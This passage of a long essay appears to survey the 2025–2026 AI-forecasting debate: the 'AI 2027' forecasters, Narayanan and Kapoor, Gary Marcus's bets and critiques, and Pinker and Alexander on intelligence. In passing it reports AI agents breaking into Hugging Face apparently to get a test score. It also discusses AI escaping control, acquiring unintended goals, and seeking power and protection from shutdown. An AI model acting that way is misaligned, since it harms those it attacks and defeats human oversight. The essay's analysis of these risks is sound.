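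The signatories were also too cautious about science. OpenAI's AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication came more than two years before the date they had in mind. People had chosen the problem, but that is also true of much human research. There is less evidence outside mathematics. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* mentions an AI-generated paper that, according to the AI's developer, Intology, was accepted at a leading conference on language technology in 2025, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. Acceptance is weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has also had two committees judge the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

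Agents did much worse when experts who knew the research question well judged their papers. The failures described earlier came from agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The team repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The forecast therefore still looks reasonable for research in which a computer can't check the answer.

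When signatories from either camp were wrong, they had underestimated AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that their thesis never depended on AI being weak. The forecasters have more reason to revise their views, because their predictions about society follow from their predictions about AI's capabilities.

### The forecasters' changing dates

The forecasters have revised their timelines several times, using different milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher*, a milestone used in the research behind "AI 2027", can do the best human researcher's whole job. The last milestone in the table, AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, is close to strong AGI.

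| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland and Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
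| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

They moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier during 2026. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on its quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how they average the predictions. Their preferred method, which groups similar predictions, originally gave 58 to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gave 75%. They were also grading their own predictions, though they chose the less flattering method.

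In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's date for the automated coder moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began to rely on a new measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and one doubling would raise it to 1, making them twice as fast as without AI.

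The large change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put the real world five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

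The forecasters projected the trend in several ways. The simpler methods put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match the speed-up of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. These methods are less independent than they seem, because they share a few uncertain inputs: METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated, and people's own reports of how much AI helps them. The forecasters published quickly, warned that there might be errors, and had not yet worked out why their model had been so wrong.

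People became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's view after the disappointing release of GPT-5. The two asked how reliable those people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly changed their dates by a year or more largely because of one METR report. They have a better excuse, because METR was estimating the thing their forecast depends on, whereas GPT-5 was mostly an attempt to make ChatGPT easier to use. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide, and the lower end would have been much less alarming.

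The new dates are hard to reconcile with the joint statement. Just under a year after agreeing that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave something very similar a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They now want such a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher. The milder policies in the statement are compatible with this position, but Kokotajlo and Lifland no longer seem to think those policies would be enough.

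### The promised metrics

The signatories ended by saying that they were working together on metrics to show in advance which of the two futures was coming. No joint set of metrics seems to have appeared since. Each camp has instead developed its own way of measuring progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor had planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into a system that would warn when agents became capable enough to transform a particular field. The closest thing so far is CRUX, the project behind the App Store trial. Its 17 members are said to hold a range of views about AI's future. They include Helen Toner and Steve Newman, whose Golden Gate Institute for AI has tried to identify the cruxes of the disagreement between the two camps. None of them helped write "AI 2027". CRUX gives agents a few long, messy tasks and lets people help with incidental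 obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. This shows what agents can do at their best, but with only one or two tasks at a time, luck can affect the result.

The forecasters measure how much AI speeds up AI research. On the day the forecasters published their new dates, Kapoor and colleagues announced more tests of open-ended research. They also grouped many AI company chiefs with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both ignore what slows AI's effects on society.

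Anthropic's speed-up and the agents' failures at open-ended research can both be real. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 41% of research work instantaneous and had no effect on the other 59%, research would go about 1.7 times as fast. Agents could speed up Anthropic this much without being able to carry out an open-ended project by themselves. This roughly matches the prediction in the first point of the joint statement, except that Kokotajlo and Lifland find the speed-up dramatic.

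This suggests that both camps could track the share of the work that people still do at their old pace. A 25-fold speed-up, the figure in the research behind "AI 2027", would require that share to fall to 4% or less. Repeated tests of open-ended research could show whether the share is falling, and company records could show whether the speed-up is rising with it. Outsiders can run the tests but would need the companies' help with the records.

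### Moderated debates and written rebuttals

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of Alexander talking past them was his reply on forecasting. He brought up human evolution on the African savanna, and they asked whether he thought they believed a time traveller from there could predict elections. They had read the passage several times and still couldn't tell where they disagreed with him.

They preferred moderated conversations edited before publication, but at least two of the debates with the other camp were live. On 6 May 2025 Kapoor debated Lifland at a virtual event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which had invited people to register and watch (MacKenzie, *Live Debate*). Kapoor also debated Kokotajlo in 2025, before Alexander's critique appeared that July, and the two met again before a live audience in 2026.

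The Lifland debate still produced some agreement. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary with commentary, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible, though he thought rapid progress much more likely. Both men wanted AI companies to be more open about what their models could do, and governments to prepare for shocks such as sudden job losses. Two of the policy points in the joint statement are broader versions of these proposals, so much of the agreement on policy existed six months before the statement and two months before the workshop.

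Kapoor and Lifland disagreed about how long people would supervise AI. Kapoor expected many jobs to become checking and monitoring AI's work. Lifland thought this would last only briefly, until AI became better than people at monitoring AI. The joint statement's rule against giving current AI control of critical systems does not address this question. The summary's writer also thought that Narayanan and Kapoor might have a blind spot about competition with China and spying on AI companies, which the joint statement didn't correct.

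Kapoor and Kokotajlo's 2026 debate took place during a live edition of *Hard Fork*, a technology podcast. The New York Times' *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 3* introduces Kokotajlo as someone who thinks an unprecedented acceleration is "just around the corner", and recommends the joint statement as further reading. Although both had signed the statement, they were evidently still useful opponents on stage, since they had agreed mainly about the years before any such acceleration.

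Alexander's written critique achieved more than Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint implies. AI Futures Project published it as a supplement to the debates and thanked Narayanan and Kapoor for taking part in them. Alexander pressed them on recursive self-improvement, and the joint statement quotes their answer in a footnote, including their admission that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. A written argument is also easier to check, as with Alexander's figure for doctors who use ChatGPT.

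Debates seem to have been better for finding policies that both camps supported, and written criticism for making someone answer an awkward question. The joint statement took months longer than either, but it produced forecasts with specific dates that both camps had accepted in advance. Some of those forecasts have already failed, and neither camp can blame this on the other misunderstanding its position.

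### Kokotajlo's concession about his 2021 forecast

Kokotajlo's most often cited concession also came from a conversation, but it is hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in September 2025 that he had admitted on a podcast to misjudging AI's social effects, without naming the podcast. By then he had talked to Narayanan at least twice and had also debated Kapoor. The first conversation with Narayanan was Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), which was meant to find common ground and was recorded before either camp published its famous text. The second was the June 2025 debate published by Bankless.

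The evidence for the concession therefore comes mainly from his opponents, but there is little reason to doubt their account, because his colleague Alexander had already listed some of the predictions the forecast got wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. They pointed out that by 2025 many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, which hadn't happened, while few had expected chatbots to flatter some users into delusions. If they are right, Kokotajlo's forecasts of when AI will automate research deserve more trust than his forecasts of how presidents, voters and companies will respond.

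This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy is a prediction about society. They partly address this by saying that individuals' habits change slowly but predictably, while reforms that need many people to cooperate are much less predictable. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in the delay. But if nobody can predict when such reforms will happen, some could come sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

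## Gary Marcus and the safety researchers

People on both sides of the debate quote and attack Gary Marcus. He doubts that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. His doubts appeal to people who consider AI doom a fantasy. But he also thinks that unreliable AI in careless hands is dangerous enough to need strict regulation, which appeals to people who warn of catastrophe.

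According to a short Publishers Weekly review, Marcus argues in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley* that AI will never "save society" because it predicts sequences of words without understanding them. He reports getting a ChatGPT response that a kilogram of bricks weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers. He also calls the technology dangerous and asks for checks and balances.

The two views are compatible, because a system can do damage without being clever. In "AI 2027" the danger comes from AI that is better than people at nearly everything, while Marcus worries about people relying on AI that isn't good enough. The two sides should therefore react differently to progress, since a more capable model brings Kokotajlo's scenario closer, but a more reliable one should reduce at least some of the harm Marcus expects.

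In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, along with Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), an interview by the news agency AFP, reports that he did not sign the one-sentence statement warning of extinction two months later. He asked why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on AI at all.

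In the same interview, in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Marcus said he could imagine very serious harm. Someone might use AI to cause chaos in the markets, the victims might wrongly blame Russia, and the conflict might escalate to nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said. He was more worried about disinformation in elections. In a TED talk that April, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), he called for a global non-profit organisation to regulate AI.

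### Whether larger models would stop making mistakes

Marcus and Scott Alexander were arguing about language models before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Marcus published simple questions that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, got wrong. The model answered "my mom's house" when asked where to find clothes that someone had left at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked up. It also gave 17 as the number of frogs on a log after two of the original six left and three more joined. Marcus concluded that the model had learned which words go together without learning how the world works.

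In June 2022 Alexander tried such questions on GPT-3, a much larger model, and it answered most of them correctly. By then Marcus had found other questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander predicted that larger models would get those right too, and that Marcus would then find new ones. Marcus replied that correct answers to particular questions proved little, since developers might have trained their models on his published examples and a slight change of wording might bring the mistakes back.

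Alexander also made a bet about image generators, with one of his readers rather than with Marcus. Image generators at the time mixed up the parts of complicated requests, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander bet that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five such requests right. Three months after making the bet, he announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim when readers objected to his scoring. He won in 2025 with the image generator in ChatGPT.

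Alexander was right about the test cases, since current models easily answer questions about frogs and dry cleaning. It is less clear whether they improved because they are larger. In a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene for the World Science Festival, Marcus said that most of the recent progress had come from sources other than size. Developers now combine language models with loops, rules and programs that run code, which he counts as *symbolic AI*, the older approach in which programmers write explicit instructions. He has long argued that neural networks would need additions of this kind.

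Marcus has a point, because the systems that pass these tests are more than larger versions of GPT-3. Developers have also trained them to reason at length and given them tools. But a tool that runs code is useful only if the code is right, and in these systems the language model writes the code. The question also matters less for AI doom than for the history of AI, because if a system can do dangerous things, it makes little difference whether the ability comes from the model or from the software around it.

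### The debate with Liron Shapira

Marcus and Shapira debated for two hours in May 2025. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) presents the question as whether P(doom) is about 50% or less than 1%. Marcus and Shapira discussed whether superintelligence is a real possibility, whether humanity has a kind of immune system, and whether AI could improve itself.

The 50% estimate is Shapira's, and he gave the same figure in 2026 in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, along with a 10% chance of "foom", in which AI suddenly improves itself to far beyond human level. If both figures cover the same period, foom accounts for at most 10 of his 50 percentage points, so self-improvement is less of a crux for him than for Alexander.

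How far apart Marcus and Shapira are depends partly on what counts as doom. Marcus's main argument for a low P(doom), which he set out most fully in September 2026, is that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. That is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than other catastrophes, but a much weaker reason to dismiss permanent disempowerment, because an AI could take control of governments and economies and leave most people alive. Someone could agree with Marcus that the chance of extinction is under 1% and still have a high P(doom) if they count disempowerment as doom.

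### "AI 2027" and a book about extinction

Marcus criticised "AI 2027" in his newsletter the same month. He found the story vivid but objected that it depends on a long series of uncertain events happening on schedule. For example, if a story has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 3% chance of happening.

This is a fair warning to readers who find the story convincing because it is so detailed. But Alexander and Lifland had already accepted that the details were unlikely, and the general outcome doesn't depend on all of them. Even if China never steals the model and no one leaks a memo to a newspaper, AI could still automate its own research and escape control. To show that this outcome is unlikely, Marcus has to argue against the steps that every version of the story shares, chiefly that AI will soon be able to do AI research. He does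 doubt this step, but because of his view of language models rather than the length of the story.

In September 2025 Marcus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the *Times Literary Supplement*. In a note to his newsletter's readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he placed himself between the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the book the most important of the decade, and the *New York Times*, which had likened it to Scientology. His advice was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." A year later he still thought the book useful for getting people to take AI risk seriously, and called it the best attempt he had seen to explain how AI could kill everyone, but he found that explanation weak and unconvincing.

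### Agreeing on a definition of AGI

Marcus also joined Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks for a podcast conversation in 2025. That October he and Hendrycks co-wrote "A Definition of AGI" with Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. This is a lower standard than the joint statement's strong AGI, which has to match top humans.

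The paper borrows its structure from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. It divides intelligence into ten abilities and gives each up to ten points:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from experience as a person does in a new job.

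This lets people with very different expectations measure progress the same way without accepting each other's forecasts. Marcus can cite the zero as evidence that something basic is missing, while someone who expects AGI soon can cite the 30-point gain between two models.

Since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on this scale, a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis but was otherwise the same would still score 57. That is reasonable for a test of whether AI matches an educated adult, since very few educated adults can prove famous theorems. But it makes the total a poor measure of danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed to be good at hacking, and could have done it with a low score for hearing.

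### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for six years, finally as senior adviser on its readiness for AGI, and left in October 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

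At odds of ten to one, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025, when 54 people had made forecasts. Both men have promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the winner gains only the right to choose where the loser's money goes.

Marcus and Brundage want to know what is technically possible, so a task can count for Brundage even if nobody has attempted it. Each task may take up to roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges will decide, and may take months to do so.

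The judges have not ruled on anything yet, so the right-hand column is an estimate from public evidence.

| Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Open, and hard to score |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Likely to count |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Open; depends on reliability |
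| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Open; "almost any" is demanding |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open; depends on reliability |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Length achieved, freedom from bugs not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Unlikely so far |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Unlikely so far |
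| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries almost unaided | Arguable since November 2026 |
| Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Close, but the test is strict |

Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would manage this for the novel before 2030, two years after the bet's deadline, and a 90% chance for the proofs.

Code is harder to assess. The C compiler that Claude wrote for Carlini cost far less than the limit. It works, but that doesn't show it has no bugs. Carlini is also an expert, whereas the task allows only a written description or conversations with a non-expert. The judges will have to decide how literally to take "bug-free", since few human programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug.

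The mathematical task originally covered any proof. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on definitions and theorems already in computer-readable libraries, or that someone can trace back to them with a little extra reading. The AI must convert all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers would have only about a 36% chance of a perfect score, and it would need a success rate of almost 97% to have an even chance. Computer-checked proofs written by AI are encouraging for Brundage, but translating someone else's argument faithfully is a different task from finding a new one.

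The scientific task could now be judged either met or unmet. OpenAI's AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication involved less human guidance than the Riemann proof. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem can be a "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" discovery, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

A reader commented under the bet that AI which could write prize-winning books or make such discoveries would be well beyond AGI, so Marcus had got a good deal. Brundage can lose both writing tasks and still win, but he would then need all eight of the others. Several of those require AI to avoid mistakes such as inventing facts in an obituary, citing imaginary cases in a brief or leaving bugs in code. The bet may therefore depend more on AI's reliability, which Marcus has criticised all along, than on its brilliance. With just over a year left, Marcus still seems more likely to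 win, though by a smaller margin than the 2025 forecast suggests.

The result will provide little evidence about AI doom, because an AI could fail the film test and still be able to attack a power grid. The two men also agree about more than the bet implies. Brundage thinks AI will probably progress very quickly but wants some "brakes", and Marcus worries about rapid progress without similar progress in alignment.

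### What Marcus made of the new mathematics

When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus said nobody outside the company could tell what they meant. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had not described the system's design, its training or how often it failed. He said the system might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of proof-checking software "with no generality whatsoever".

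He was more definite about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge and Claude had also relied on Lean, the proof-checking language, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for it by at least hundreds of people. Biology, business and robotics have nothing similar. He compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

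Marcus's point about verification remains convincing. He had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on it would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and Narayanan reached a similar view. His comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use for programming and office work. His argument about human guidance also became outdated quickly, because OpenAI released its matrix multiplication proof two days later.

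Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people had for three decades named such a proof as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is too low for a bomb, using a process that might go further. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI.

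Marcus and Yudkowsky contradict each other less than it seems, and Yudkowsky was not answering Marcus. Both think the method works where someone can check the result. Marcus lists fields where checking is hard, while Yudkowsky worries about AI research, where he thinks checking is easy.

### "No, Anderson Cooper"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked there and at OpenAI for about three years in total. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The resulting headlines included Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

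Marcus first responded on 9 September 2026 in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*. He wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon and paid too little attention to present harms, but he found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall used Marcus's response to argue that left-leaning critics of AI should not dismiss the warnings as an industry trick.

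The next day, after Coxon had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years, Marcus (2026) replied at length in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He first defended Coxon against personal attacks, saying that people had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus accepted that Coxon was in a position to know what his colleagues thought and was right to accuse the companies of hubris. He also accepted that at least some companies sincerely believe the danger is real.

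Marcus denied that this made them right, because people who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how the rest of the world works. He argued that even if machines wanted to take over, which he doesn't expect any time soon, and nobody could unplug them, anyone predicting extinction would still have to explain how the machines would kill every human being. He said he had never seen anyone from that community answer this with "nuance and sophistication". In his view, they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, although they are imagining the largest war in history.

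Some safety researchers would reject the demand for a detailed plan. Yudkowsky has often argued that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. This is a good reply to someone who says that people would win, but it is less effective against Marcus's narrower argument, because losing a war doesn't usually mean that everyone on the losing side dies. An AI might kill everyone on purpose or as a side effect of something else, but someone who predicts this has to explain why no one would survive.

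The title of his post also answers a stronger claim than the one he was criticising. Coxon said that AI *could* kill everyone, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive. To refute Hubinger, Marcus would have to show that the probability is much lower than 10%, but he mostly argues that the other side has failed to make its case.

Marcus was harsher about what "Doomers" have achieved. He estimated that they had raised perhaps a billion dollars, and said that none of the safety work they sponsored has produced a working solution to the core problem. He also thinks their warnings have mainly made AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill us all.

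Hubinger would agree with part of this, since he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He sees this as a reason to be afraid. The claim about investors is plausible, since a technology that could end the world sounds powerful, but Marcus gives no evidence that these warnings caused the investment. Investors had other reasons to believe in AI, including its rapidly improving abilities. Marcus lists "the Pause letter", which he had signed himself, among the Doomers' successes at getting publicity.

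### How far his view has moved since 2023

Marcus's view of the extinction risk from AI has hardly changed. In 2023 he called the threat overblown and said he didn't know whether extinction could happen. In 2026 he firmly rejected the idea of extinction within the next few years but was less firm about the longer term, writing that AI will presumably become superintelligent eventually.

Marcus now describes the nearer dangers more bluntly. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus told Fox Business in October that AI will cost human lives, and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks are enough. He has also taken up new concerns, such as what AI companies are doing to openness in science, which the mathematician Terence Tao has warned about.

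The larger change is in how Marcus sees the people who warn of doom. In 2023 he joined some of them in asking for a pause. In 2026 he blamed them for helping OpenAI and Anthropic, which he thinks may prove to be one of the worst things humanity has done. He still wants much of the regulation they want, and still can't understand why people who fear that AI will kill everyone keep building it.

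## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

Steven Pinker was initially less worried about AI than Marcus. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he treated AI doom as one of several exaggerated fears that discourage people from solving real problems. When Scott Alexander challenged him about this in September 2026, Pinker defended the core of his argument. They also argued over whether Pinker had been fair to the people he criticised.

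### Pinker's case in 2018

Pinker's main argument in the book was that thinking is different from wanting. An intelligent system finds ways to reach a goal, but it has to get the goal from somewhere else. People often want to dominate each other because their ancestors had to compete to survive and reproduce, though Pinker joked that women are highly intelligent and don't have this defect. Nobody breeds AI systems through that kind of competition.

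He also mocked the idea that intelligence is a magic potion that can solve any problem. However clever a system is, it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. He thought that without human help it would be a powerless brain in a vat.

Many stories of AI doom involve a machine that takes its instructions too literally, for example by flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker replied that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would hardly put it in charge of the world without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand what the engineers meant. He expected companies to develop AI gradually and make it safe as they went, as engineers do with bridges.

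In an op-ed that spring, Pinker added that "moaning about doom" is harmful in itself. His book cites a 2013 survey of people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century. Most of them agreed that because the future looks grim, we should focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. This is weak evidence of harm, since gloomy people may be more likely to believe both. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a blog post replying to the op-ed, objects instead that a small number of people working on alignment could hardly be a serious problem. That was reasonable in 2018, but warnings about AI now reach a mass audience, so Pinker's worry about their effects is more relevant, though it still has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

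### The challenge

On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in public. He proposed a debate with an audience vote and money at stake.

In his open letter, Pinker compared this to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two options and reward cutting remarks, and that the result depends partly on who is in the audience. Alexander had called him a veteran of dozens of debates, but Pinker said he had done only one of this kind, which began with the writer Malcolm Gladwell calling his hair effeminate. He did not object to bets, but thought people should bet on checkable predictions rather than on which speaker an audience prefers.

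### Whether intelligence is a single thing

Pinker and Alexander had already argued about intelligence in 2022, in a long email exchange that included Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Alexander expected larger models to correctly answer Marcus's test questions, such as how many trophies two and one make, but Pinker doubted it. In a 2023 interview, Pinker said that AI still couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

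In his letter of September 2026, Pinker makes the argument more generally. He thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, drawing a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and extending it to a superintelligence that knows everything. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what someone has found out by observation and experiment. If he is right, nobody can tell from AI's progress in chess, translation and programming how well it will do at running a war.

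Alexander replied on 6 October that he needed nothing so elaborate. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will be more intelligent than people. He granted that progress will "no doubt" level off eventually, but saw no good reason to think it would do so just below the human level. He listed Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 and compared them with what happened next. GPT-4 could add two and one, and an OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases.

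Alexander also draws on psychology, Pinker's own field, to argue against him. Psychologists use *g* for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others, and Pinker has written about it himself. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats and primates, and across animal species. He thinks it holds for AI too, because the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

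The strongest part of this reply is its point about Pinker's record of predictions. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete, METR's best-known measure of progress, has grown roughly exponentially since 2023. Pinker's theory of intelligence led him to expect less improvement than occurred three times, so it deserves less trust the fourth time. Alexander slightly overstates the record when he writes that Pinker seemed to find any further improvement implausible at each stage, since a person can doubt exponential growth and still expect some growth.

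The comparison with *g* is less persuasive. A newer model usually has more computing power, more data and more training of every kind than the one before, so its scores would rise together even if the underlying abilities were separate. A general factor also allows large gaps between abilities. In 2026 AI was proving famous theorems while agents were still writing research papers that experts rejected.

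Alexander shows that "more intelligent" is a meaningful phrase, and his argument doesn't require an AI that knows everything, so Pinker's remark about omniscience doesn't apply to it. But his reply does little to rebut the claim about observation and experiment, which Narayanan had illustrated with clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor also name tasks, such as forecasting elections, at which they expect AI to stop improving near the level of trained people. Pinker doesn't, so it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong.

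Pinker's essay of 23 November did not end the disagreement. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir" but deducts half of it because he took fifty pages. Pinker has held this position since 2018. After four years, Alexander had much more evidence that AI would keep improving, but Pinker's question about how far better reasoning can replace investigating the world was still unanswered.

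### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

Safety researchers agree with Pinker that thinking is different from wanting, an idea they call the *orthogonality thesis*. But they draw the opposite conclusion from it, since an AI that could have any goal could have a terrible one. The thesis gives no reason to expect either a hostile AI or a friendly one. It also weakens Pinker's answer to the story of the flooded town, because a machine can understand exactly what its makers meant and not want to do it.

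They also deny that AI would need a human-like urge to dominate in order to seek power. Most goals are easier to reach with more money and computing power, and with nobody able to switch you off, so an AI might seek all of these as means to an end. This is usually called *instrumental convergence*. A supermarket chain, for example, can seek a larger market share without any biological drive for dominance. Pinker's account of evolution explains why people enjoy power for its own sake, but an AI could seek power without enjoying it.

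This argument shows that power would be useful to an AI with a goal, but not that real systems will pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Most people would find a billion dollars useful but don't rob banks, because they care about other things and expect to get caught. An AI trained to finish tasks within limits might be like them.

Much therefore depends on what training produces. By Robbins's account, Alexander argues that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended, as Agent-4 does in "AI 2027". Pinker had asked where a machine would get a dangerous goal if evolution hadn't given it one, and training is a plausible answer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently for a test score, fit this explanation fairly well.

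Four days after his essay appeared, Pinker took his case to Michael Shermer's podcast. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) opens with the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. This framing helps Pinker, because the answer is probably no. But Alexander's argument requires only that some AI systems pick up bad goals by accident while companies are making them more capable. The sceptic's best reply to that would be evidence that developers can notice and correct such goals in time.

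### Alexander's odds and the year 2027

Pinker begins his November essay with the passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He titles this part "Really? Really?" Alexander had said he would like to read Pinker's sentences aloud to him on a stage and ask this after each one.

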